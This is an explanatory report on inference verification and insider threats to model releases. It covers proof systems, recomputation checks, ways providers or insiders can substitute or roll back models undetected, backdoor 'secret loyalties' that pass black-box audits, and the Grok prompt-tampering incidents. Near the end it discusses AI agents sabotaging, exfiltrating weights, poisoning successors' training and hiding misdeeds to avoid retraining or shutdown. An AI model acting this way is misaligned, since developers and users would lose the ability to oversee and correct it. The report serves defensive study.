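According to Solberg, the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences are independent, a 100-token reply has less than a 0.1% chance of matching throughout. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model would therefore fail the exact check on nearly every reply.

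A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version. Evaluators would then have to test that version, just as they have to test the 4-bit copy if users get that one.

FlashProve also has a looser policy, which accepts tokens other than the top choice within set limits. Ticong points out that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated. If the limits are generous, a cheaper model that writes similar text might pass. Somebody should measure how often the most likely substitutes pass before anyone relies on this policy.

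### What a passing proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the window of text. If the window contains most of a reply, a pass shows that the model would have continued with that token, but not that it wrote the rest of the reply. The prover can also check every token of a reply under the looser policy. Anthropic measured no difference in speed, so a user who wants to rely on the whole reply has good reason to ask for the full check.

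Even a check of every token can miss a deletion. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a shortened reply as a complete one. If a model gives medical advice and then warns that the dose is dangerous for children, the server could remove the warning and every remaining token would still pass. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers.

The window holds 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together, which a long system prompt could fill by itself. According to Anthropic's technical report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

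The user also needs to get the commitment from someone other than the provider. A dishonest provider could commit to a poor model and then give valid proofs that its answers came from that model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites research showing that a provider could match the advertised number of parameters but set enough weights to zero to avoid most of the computation. An evaluator could guard against this by requesting proofs during its tests and publishing the commitment with the results.

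Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties. They also proved in Lean that a slow reference verifier accepts only the statements that the security theorem covers. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

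### Other proof systems

FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. In a comparison by Anthropic, reported by Infobae, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds, although the two measurements may not come from the same hardware.

Attestable, which launched in August 2026, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model. The company had not released its code by the time of Anthropic's report. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results from one H100. Its system handles about 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve, but also uses whole numbers for the main multiplications.

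Solberg's own system, Sable, competes with FlashProve and covers more of the reply. Its proofs cover every generated token, the stopping rule, and any random sampling. The random numbers depend partly on a value that the user supplies, so the server's operator can't simply choose them. The operator could still refuse requests until a new value from the user leads to an answer the operator prefers, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals. The user has to receive the full input, including any system prompt, or the proof won't match.

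| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on an A100 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds on an H100 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Random samples from one reply | 570 seconds on an RTX 6000D | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

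Sable's proofs are larger, at about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg estimates that each proof costs 6.4 cents to make. Making one takes about 50 times as much GPU time as running Sable's own serving software and about 90 times as much as running ordinary 8-bit software, close to FlashProve's overhead.

Sable is unsuitable for closed models because every proof reveals some encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a user could reconstruct the entire model. These leaks do no harm when the weights are open, and anyone with the files can recompute Sable's commitment.

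*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead uses methods that let a server compute on data it can't read. It claims that its approach is 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for one pass through Llama-2-7B, but the guarantees are weaker.

### Why the same weights give different numbers

Repeating the calculation takes far less work than proving it was done correctly, but the repeat rarely gives exactly the same numbers, even when nobody has cheated. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

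GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the software, the hardware and the number of requests the server handles together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different token scores when the server is busy. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token then follows from a different text.

### Recomputing a reply with some tolerance

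A verifier avoids this chain of differences by running the model on the whole reply instead of generating a new one. The model processes the text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and the verifier compares the numbers at each position.

TOPLOC, a 2025 method, has the provider save a short record of the largest values in the model's final layer. The verifier runs the reply through the claimed model and accepts the record if the resulting values are close enough to the recorded ones. According to Song, the record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,024-token reply. FlashProve's proof for the same amount of text is more than 2,000 times larger.

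DiFR, also from 2025, can check each randomly chosen token. Suppose Q gives "yes" a probability of 0.600 and chooses it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.600. If the verifier knows the random number, it can work out which token Q should have chosen. A rounding difference that turns 0.600 into 0.599 changes the choice about once in 1,000 tokens. A substitute that gives "yes" a probability of 0.500 changes it about once in ten. Over 100 tokens like this, a server running Q would probably produce no mismatches and the substitute about ten.

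Song reports that DiFR separates 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999. If a tester picks one sample from each model, the copy's sample gets the more suspicious score more than 99.9% of the time. The rate of false alarms still depends on the threshold the tester sets. Another method, SVIP, trains a small model on the large one's internal values. It misses fewer than 5% of substitutes and wrongly flags fewer than 3% of honest replies.

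These methods work only if the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and sometimes the random seed. Anyone can meet these conditions for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer could run the checks on its own servers, or a government institute with a copy of the weights could run them.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is designed for open-weight models. The provider keeps using its normal GPU software and commits to evidence that an auditor can check later. Its designers argue that a provider can get around statistical fingerprints and that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation for production.

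### Making the numbers repeat exactly

As with repeated conversions, a tolerance leaves room for tampering that exact repetition would remove.

In Verde, several providers run the same request and a referee settles disagreements. The system performs floating-point operations in a fixed order. Song reports that Verde's software slows calculations on one GPU by 58% to 98%. Verde also requires at least one of the providers to be honest.

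Whole-number arithmetic is another solution, since adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order as long as the values stay within the processor's range. Solberg built serving software that gives each user the same result whatever other requests it is handling. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version but took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

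The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, also fell from 83.2% to 81.8%, while the two ordinary 8-bit versions that Solberg tested lost at most 0.2 points. The model's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 13.7% of positions. A developer might accept the larger drop in accuracy for a service where integrity matters most.

### Proving random parts of a calculation

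A provider can save work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Song applies this to ordinary floating-point serving. The software records the intermediate values while the model writes its reply. The provider then commits to these values, and a hash determines which blocks the provider must prove. Each block's proof starts from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from block to block and the tolerance for them can stay small.

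If a fraction σ of the blocks is wrong, k random samples find at least one wrong block with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half the blocks wrong, ten samples miss them all once in 1,024 tries. But a provider could start again with different random values until the hash chose only correct blocks. Song therefore uses 105 samples in each of three groups. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than one chance in a trillion of avoiding detection.

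At this default setting, however, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and the check isn't guaranteed to catch it. Reducing the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much work for each proof. The design is useful against a provider that saves money by running a smaller model for whole replies, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a change to one line of code in a long program. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output.

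In Song's tests, the method wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million honest blocks. In another test, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, including 4-bit weights and an altered system prompt. Swapping an expert for a single token was harder to detect, with success rates of 11.5% on one model and 38.0% on another. Song, an independent researcher, tested his own system, and nobody has yet reported repeating the tests.

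Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report reducing proving time from minutes to milliseconds. They tested their method on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, an image classifier. At that speed a provider could check far more replies than with FlashProve, so the method's error rates against a provider that knows how it works matter more than further gains in speed.

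### Judging from the answers alone

Model equality testing needs no help from the provider. A tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, this kind of test usually failed to detect quantized copies.

Statistical comparison of answers becomes much weaker when the provider mixes answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, a tester can usually detect the difference from about 200 answers. If it uses the substitute for one request in five, the share of "yes" answers falls only from 60% to 58%, and the tester needs about 5,000 answers. At one request in 100, the tester needs about two million.

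A tester who looks for a small change in an average needs four times as many answers when the substitute model is used half as often. Song cites results in which model equality testing failed when the provider substituted 20% of answers or fewer. Proofs and recomputation check each answer separately, so the number of checks needed grows much more slowly as substitution becomes rarer.

### Anthropic's production prototype

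Anthropic has also worked on its own servers. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap originally included a prototype of "provable inference", which *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes the roadmap describing as a way of reliably "signing" a model's outputs. According to the workshop's summary, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. The summary adds that developers have their own reason to do this, because it would help protect them from insiders and from tampering during deployment.

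On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had a prototype working on its production systems that tests whether a particular set of weights produced the outputs. The project aims for high assurance in the integrity of Anthropic's token stream. Anthropic now calls it "inference verification" and considers "provable inference" too narrow a name, because there are several ways to achieve that assurance.

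While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. Signing can expose software faults. For example, if an inference server signs each piece of a reply and a faulty program then drops a word, a system that checks the signature before passing the text on will detect the change. Anthropic's signing caught one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign.

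This shows that the system can find an accidental error in real traffic, but not how well it would resist an attacker. A signature on a token can't identify the weights that produced the token, because a server that had loaded the wrong model could sign its output in the same way. Only the prototype's other check addresses the weights, and Anthropic's update doesn't give that check's method or error rate.

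FlashProve followed two weeks later as a separate research release. Ticong reports that FlashProve is described in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in commercial Claude services. Claude users therefore still have no proof to check, though Anthropic may be able to detect some substitutions internally.

### How many replies have to be checked

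Because proving every reply takes so much computation, a provider would probably prove a random sample. The formula for sampled blocks also applies to whole replies. If a substitute model produces 1% of replies, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one of them.

The table gives the number of checks needed for the same 95%, with the GPU time and storage calculated from FlashProve's figures for 1,024-token requests:

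| Share of replies from a substitute | Random checks needed | Time on one H100 | Total size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3.2 days | 560 GB |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 323 days | 56 TB |

These numbers assume that a check covers the whole reply and never misses a substitute. The provider must also send the reply before it learns whether anyone will check it. Otherwise it could use the right model for the checked requests and the substitute for the rest.

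Random checks work well against a provider that is trying to save money, because it has to substitute many replies to save a worthwhile amount. If it substitutes one in 100, an auditor needs less than an hour of GPU time to catch it. A large developer could produce three million proofs, but few outside evaluators could request or check that many.

An attacker with a specific target can tamper with far fewer than one in a million replies. Suppose a service answers 100 million requests a day, and somebody replaces the model only for one journalist, who sends 20 of them. Random checks across the whole service would need about 15 million proofs to have a 95% chance of including one of those 20 replies. If the journalist's own software requested a proof for every reply, the first proof would already cover one of the 20. Users should therefore be able to choose which replies the provider has to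 prove, including replies from several days ago.

This doesn't help if the attacker is the one receiving the replies. Someone inside the company could send requests to a version of the model without safeguards and would have no reason to ask for proof. The developer would have to check all its traffic to be sure of finding these requests, so recomputation that takes little computing power is more useful here than a few perfect proofs.

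Checks that take little compute produce many false alarms, however. If a method wrongly flags 3% of honest replies, it will raise about 30,000 false alarms in a million replies, and perhaps one flagged reply will have come from a substitute model. The developer could then run the exact proof on only the flagged replies, which would take one H100 a little over three days instead of 108 days for all million. This works only if the developer serves the whole-number version of the model, because otherwise honest replies would also fail the exact proof.

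## What could an insider with signing authority still do?

Suppose Q, the 4-bit copy, passes every check described so far. Its digest appears in the evaluation record, the signed manifest and the server's attestation, and a proof ties a user's answer to Q's weights. Each check compares something with a value that a person at the developer approved. The signature on that value proves only that somebody with the private key approved it, not that the signer was honest or had read the evaluation.

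SLSA, a framework for recording how an artifact was made, defines an insider threat as an authorised person introducing an unauthorised change. An earlier SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, places two harder cases outside the framework's scope. In one, a producer deliberately submits harmful code while following every proper process. In the other, two trusted people collude to write and approve a bad change. The draft illustrates the first case with a popular extension whose author sells it to a new owner, who makes it mine bitcoin at the users' expense. The new owner's signature on the harmful version would still be genuine.

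A transparency log makes misuse riskier for the signer but doesn't prevent it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for such logs, states that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Issuers, the people or organisations that sign, can be held accountable only if the misuse leaves a trace and somebody looks at it.

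### Seven ways to misuse the authority

Let d be the digest of the artifact users believe they are getting. The table refers to the four claims as evaluation (the tests ran on d), approval (the approval names d), loading (the server loaded d) and answer (the reply came from d).

| What the insider does | Claims that break | Trace that remains | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an artifact that nobody evaluated | Evaluation | An approval with no evaluation of the same digest | Anyone who can search the evaluation records |
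| Approves an artifact that somebody compromised before its evaluation | None | Possibly something in the training data or logs | People who can examine the training records or the weights |
| Falsifies the evaluation record | Evaluation, if the record names the wrong artifact; none, if only the score is false | The original transcripts and the evaluator's own copy of the result | The evaluator, or anyone who can repeat the test |
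| Leaves files out of the manifest | Loading and answer, for the artifact as a whole | The list of ignored files in the signature | A verifier who reads the list |
| Changes reference values or verification rules | Loading and answer | The edited values or rules, and any attestations that users kept | Anyone who compares an attestation with the evaluation record |
| Approves two versions and serves one of them to chosen users | Loading and answer, for those users | A second signature, and the evidence those users received | Those users, or somebody who watches the log |
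| Brings back an older signed version | Loading and answer, for users who expect the current version | The old digest in the servers' attestations | Users who know the current digest |

The approval claim holds in every row because d always has a genuine signature, so a verifier who checks only the signature would miss all seven.

### Approvals and records that don't match the tests

An insider who signs an unevaluated artifact leaves a signature with no matching evaluation record. In the invented release, an engineer searched the developer's log for checkpoint C's digest and found that nobody had evaluated C. A user who had only C's signature and the published report on B would have seen nothing wrong. A missing record is also easy to explain away, since it might be late or might list the digest the model had before somebody converted it.

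An insider could supply a false evaluation record where a real one is missing. Birkholz and colleagues list falsified test results among their examples of threats to software, along with tampering with a finished package before its release. An insider at the developer can't forge an outside evaluator's signature without that evaluator's key, but results from the developer's own tests have less protection. If the same person can edit and sign those results, only colleagues who kept the transcripts could show that the score is false.

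An insider can also get an honest evaluator to sign a false statement by supplying C's digest while the servers run B. The evaluator can't detect this without the files or an attestation from the server.

### A valid digest for only part of the model

If the signer leaves a file out of the manifest, somebody can change that file without changing d. For example, if the signer excludes the chat template, the evaluators could test the weights with one template and the servers could load them with another. Every listed file would still match, so the loading claim would be true of the weights but false of the complete artifact.

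A verifier who reads the signature's list of ignored files would see that the template wasn't signed. A system prompt or filter kept outside the model's folder wouldn't appear on that list, so the verifier would have to know which components to expect.

### Changing what the verifier accepts

An insider who controls the reference values can get a different model accepted without tampering with the model's signature. Suppose the user's software accepts any server whose measurements appear on a list signed by the developer. If the insider adds the measurements of a server with different weights, the software will accept that server just as it accepts the one with Q.

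The attestation is still accurate. If it includes a digest of the weights, a user who compares that digest directly with the evaluation record will find a mismatch. Users who rely on software for the comparison see only that the check passed, so the people most likely to catch the change are those who keep old attestations or watch the list for edits.

A change to the rules can be harder to detect than a change to the list. For instance, if the insider makes the software accept machines in debug mode, the operator may be able to change the protected memory after the hardware has measured it. The attestation could then contain Q's digest while the answers came from altered weights. An auditor comparing digests would find nothing wrong, and would have to examine the history of the rules to find the change.

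### One version for the public and another for a few users

An insider can sign an altered version as a trial or an internal tool and then send it to the people they want to affect. A second signed version isn't suspicious by itself, because developers test new releases on a small share of users, and Delaney and colleagues point out that employees at frontier companies may use "helpful-only" variants.

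For everyone else, all four claims about Q remain true. An auditor who samples the whole service would need millions of checks to have a good chance of finding a change that affects one person, as the arithmetic for sampled replies showed. The target can detect the change much more easily, because the target's own software can compare the server's digest with the one in the evaluation record. The software must require that exact digest, since if it accepted any version with the developer's signature, it would accept the altered one too.

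With the log operator's help, the insider could also show the target a log that contains only the altered version, while everyone else sees one that contains only Q. Birkholz and colleagues call it equivocation when a log operator gives different people inconsistent proofs of what the log contains. Each log would look complete, so the target and the others would discover the difference only by comparing what they had received.

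An insider who wants a variant without safeguards could switch the model served only to themselves. Only the developer's records of internal access are likely to expose the switch.

### Returning to an older version

An older release can pass every check if nobody specifies which release is current. Suppose outsiders discover a prompt that defeats Q's refusals, and the developer replaces Q with a repaired version, R. If an insider brings Q back, its signature is still valid, its evaluation did take place, and the attestation correctly identifies it. All four claims are true of Q, and the loading and answer claims fail only for a user who knows that R should be running.

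Birkholz and colleagues describe a general problem with signatures, which may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable, because withdrawing individual items is too hard. Expiry dates can cause the opposite problem, since a signature may stop verifying while the signed item is still good.

Engineers also have legitimate reasons to roll back a model. They often do so when a new version has a fault, sometimes with little paperwork. An old digest in an attestation therefore shows that somebody brought back Q, but investigators would need other records to learn why.

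### A compromised model that passes every check

The second row of the table is different because every claim about d is true. Suppose someone at the developer tampers with C's training data months before the release. C learns to favour one politician in a narrow range of conversations and behaves normally otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden aim a secret loyalty.

The evaluators then test C and correctly record its digest. An insider who knows about the tampering signs the approval for C. The servers load C, and the answers come from C. All four claims are true, and every signature, attestation and proof confirms them. The checks would even reject clean weights if a colleague tried to substitute them for C, because their digest would not match the approved one.

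The evaluation is the only step in this chain that tests C's behaviour, and it may miss a narrow secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits based only on a model's answers rarely expose such loyalties, even when the auditors know whom the model favours.

Banerjee and Aarne write that methods that analyse a model's internal workings can often detect backdoors that tests of its answers miss. But they warn that an adversary could design a backdoor to evade whichever detection methods the defenders use.

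Insiders are well placed to tamper with the later stages of training. Most of the data for those stages comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker would usually need inside access to poison it. They think developers probably check this data less strictly than public text from the internet, because developers expect attacks on the public text and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

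Investigators may find little evidence afterwards. A complete training history could include the weights before and after every update and the data used for each, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing all this would create major bottlenecks. Repeating a training run also doesn't normally give identical results, so auditors who try to reproduce one may struggle to rule out tampering. Even if they prove that somebody tampered with C, the signature can't show whether the person who approved C knew about it, because an honest signer would have left the same record.

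### Release engineers and security administrators

Delaney and colleagues assess threats from people and AI systems by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills and tools needed to cause harm undetected, motive is the inclination to cause it, and opportunity is the chance that access controls and monitoring leave open. Signing authority mainly provides opportunity, and how much depends on the job.

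A release engineer chooses the files that go into a release and runs the tool that signs them, so the engineer directly controls which artifact gets approved, which files the manifest omits and whether an old version is released again. The engineer usually can't edit an outside evaluator's results or change what users' software accepts. Colleagues also see the engineer's releases every day, so they may question a strange one, at least if it has visible effects.

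Banerjee and Aarne consider junior staff a serious risk because engineers and researchers who work directly on training can reach the data and the weights, and their actions receive less attention inside the organisation than an executive's would. One of them could tamper with a model before its evaluation, without signing authority, and then let an unsuspecting release engineer approve it.

A security administrator may never sign a model, but manages the systems that determine whose signatures are accepted. Depending on how the developer divides the work, this person can add a signer, change the reference values, relax a verification rule or choose who receives an alert. The administrator also knows what the monitoring doesn't cover. An administrator who can also delete the internal logs could erase most of the traces in the table, except for copies held outside the company.

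Outsiders would find it difficult to assess insiders at this level. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in a confidential annex, how many people have each type of access, how that access is monitored and which operations need more than one person's approval. The annex would be confidential because a detailed description of the defences could help a malicious employee get around them. The public would have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

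Fear of prosecution should deter some insiders. Banerjee and Aarne note that US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To their knowledge, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using access they were authorised to have. This uncertainty matters most for the people with the widest permissions, because they can do the most harm without breaking into anything.

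### Executives who can order exceptions

An executive without a signing key may still control what gets signed. Suppose the release tool blocks C because C has no evaluation. The executive tells the release engineer that an important customer is waiting and orders an exception. The engineer signs, and the record contains the engineer's name. Unless the developer also records who ordered the exception, an outsider would blame the engineer rather than the executive.

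Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives face weaker institutional limits than other insiders. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about periods when a company's models suddenly become much more capable, since an executive could then be tempted to give a powerful model a secret loyalty and use it to influence policy or public debate.

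They support this with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. None of these involved an AI model, so they show only that leaders of large companies sometimes deceive regulators, investors or customers for years. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because the software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators tested the cars that customers could buy, but the results were still misleading.

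SLSA's definition of an insider threat doesn't fit an executive very well, because it requires the change to be unauthorised, and a sufficiently senior executive can authorise it. In that case, the threat to outsiders is the producer itself, which the draft threat list excludes.

Unlike an engineer acting alone, an executive usually needs somebody else to carry out the order, and that person may refuse, keep the message or report it. This protection disappears if the executive can give the order to an AI agent that never questions it.

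### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent that runs releases may hold credentials like a human engineer's. Its signature shows only that someone or something used those credentials. If the agent works through an engineer's account, its actions are recorded under the engineer's name. If a person secretly instructs the agent to approve a release, the record may identify only the agent.

Regulators have begun to treat AI systems as potential insiders. Delaney and colleagues point out that the insider threats covered by the EU's Code of Practice include models that commit sabotage or copy their own weights out of the developer's systems.

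Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how far AI systems take part in important decisions, including whether to deploy a model. They also recommend reporting whether a model can run commands, increase its own access or put code into production without human review. These are the right questions to ask before giving an agent signing credentials, because a model that can approve a release and also change its own permissions has the powers of both the engineer and the administrator.

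An agent could also affect several stages of the same release. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with goals its developer didn't intend might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Delaney and colleagues add that it could corrupt the AI systems that grade evaluations. If the developer uses the same model to prepare training data, grade the tests and approve the result, three apparently separate steps depend on one model's behaviour. Running each step in a separate copy wouldn't help much, because the copies have the same weights and probably the same faults.

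Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that they lack the means to cause harm. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls by having a model try to defeat them. Delaney and colleagues think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developer's aims. Criminal penalties don't deter a model. Banerjee and Aarne list retraining, modification and decommissioning as the consequences for a model that is caught, and a model that wants to avoid these has a reason to hide what it did.

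Developers don't claim to have solved the problem of human insiders. Delaney and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic said defending against "sophisticated insiders" would require more investment in security than it had made so far. They say this group includes people who work with a foreign intelligence service. Such a person could steal or misuse a signing key.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

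The best-documented insider changes to a deployed AI system were to its system prompt, not its weights. In 2025, xAI twice reported that somebody had changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved.

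According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values", and xAI reversed it after users reported it. He also argued that the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. Users caught the change this way, but only after it had affected Grok's answers.

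The second change was much easier to notice. On 14 May, Grok began inserting comments about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that an "unauthorized modification" was made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Somebody had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes and instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

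xAI said that it had thoroughly investigated and reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. VentureBeat points out that the change could have been a political stunt, a protest by an unhappy employee or a failed experiment.

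Grok's replies blamed "some rogue employee" for the May 2025 change to its prompt. When a journalist asked whether the employee was Musk himself, Grok replied that this was unlikely, since the boss wouldn't need to sneak around. A chatbot's account of who edited its prompt isn't evidence of what happened, but the second reply is a fair description of executives in general, because a person who can order a change has no need to evade the review.

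Signed weights would not have exposed either incident. xAI attributed both to the prompt and reported no change to the model, so the digest of the weights should not have changed. A manifest that included the prompt's digest could have revealed the edits, but only if something checked the prompt before Grok used it and the person making the edit lacked the authority to sign a new manifest.

The February case also shows that an insider doesn't have to be malicious. If Babuschkin's account is accurate, the employee meant to help and had enough access to change a public chatbot's answers on their own. Outsiders can't confirm the account because both explanations come from xAI.

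A developer's regular risk reports could also miss a prompt change. Under the scheme that Delaney and colleagues propose for models in internal use, a developer wouldn't need a new report just because it updated the system prompt of a model it had already assessed. This is sensible for routine edits, which may happen every week. The developer would need a new safety argument after a significant and unforeseen security incident, and an unauthorised edit could count as one, but only if the developer discovered it.

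The prompts xAI publishes don't fully establish which ones Grok uses. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's recent antisemitic replies on a prompt that included the words "You tell it like it is". Willison found that this text didn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, so anyone who relied on them to check Grok's instructions would have missed it. He noted that xAI updated the public collection by hand and suggested that it do so automatically whenever a new prompt went into service.

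## How can the power to approve a release be divided and watched?

One insider can carry out most misuses of signing authority alone. A developer can make such misuse harder by requiring more than one person to complete a release, and by publishing records that let outsiders notice when those people have made a mistake or conspired.

### Keeping four jobs apart

In accounting, separation of duties means, for example, that the person who orders goods can't approve the payment. In a model release, the jobs to separate are training, evaluating, signing and deploying. The training team produces checkpoints but can't edit evaluation records. The evaluators can read the weights but can't change them. The signers approve a digest but have no access to the servers, and the deployment engineers can load only what the signers approved.

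Software has to enforce this, or a busy team will ignore it. Suppose a deployment engineer tries to load C, the checkpoint that the developer made by retraining B. The deployment software could work like this:

1. It hashes C's files itself instead of accepting a digest from the engineer.
2. It searches for evaluation records about that digest and checks the evaluators' signatures.
3. It compares the records with a list of required tests.
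4. It looks for an approval that names the same digest.
5. It loads the files only if nothing is missing.

At step 2, the software finds no evaluation for C and refuses the request, whoever makes it. An insider who wants to ship C now needs an evaluator to sign a false record or someone to shorten the list of required tests.

The list therefore needs as much protection as the release. If the deployment engineers can edit it, they can delete the pathogen test and then load C. People outside the deployment team should have to approve each edit, and the developer should keep the old versions.

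*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, applies a similar rule to programs. It would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", whose machines run only signed code that has passed testing. Engineers couldn't type code into these systems directly. A developer that already blocks unapproved programs this way could block unapproved weights without much new technology.

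Banerjee and Aarne want the deployment log to record who approved a model, what testing it went through and how it is supposed to behave. The intended behaviour is easy to leave out, but if the approval records that C should answer routine medical questions and refuse questions about growing pathogens, nobody can later pass off its help with pathogens as intended.

Dividing the work leaves fewer people who understand all of it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that separating the teams that build data filters could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who know the whole process. Releases have the same problem, because someone has to understand all four jobs to notice that the records don't match. That person should not also hold a signing key.

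### Three signatures out of five

Threshold signing requires any k of n people to approve a release. In the simplest version, each of five people holds a separate key, and verifiers require valid signatures from any three of them. Alternatively, the developer can split one private key into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign.

For example, the developer could split the private key from the toy RSA example at the start of this report, which was 7. The developer uses 7 as the starting value of a curve, 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each of the five signers one of its heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of these points determine the curve, but any two fit curves with many different starting values. The first three signers could recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

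They can sign without recovering the key. To sign the digest 4, each of them raises 4 to the power of their own share, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The results are 16, 4 and 25. Software then combines these using the same multipliers as exponents: 16³ × 25 ÷ 4³. In this arithmetic, dividing by 4³ is the same as multiplying by 16, because 4³ × 16 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. So the software calculates 16³ × 25 × 16 = 1,638,400, which leaves a remainder of 16, the same signature that the complete key produces.

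Whoever splits a key sees the whole key. Well-designed systems avoid this by having the signers create their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists in one place.

When a key is split, a verifier still checks one ordinary signature with one public key. That signature usually doesn't show which three people took part, as signatures made with separate keys would. A developer that splits a key should therefore also log each person's approval, so that investigators know whom to question.

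Suppose each of the five signers has a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the small chances of four and five gives about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. The table shows how this chance changes with other thresholds. It also gives the chance that too few signers are available, if each is unreachable 10% of the time.

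| Signatures needed | Corrupt signers can approve a release alone | Too few signers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

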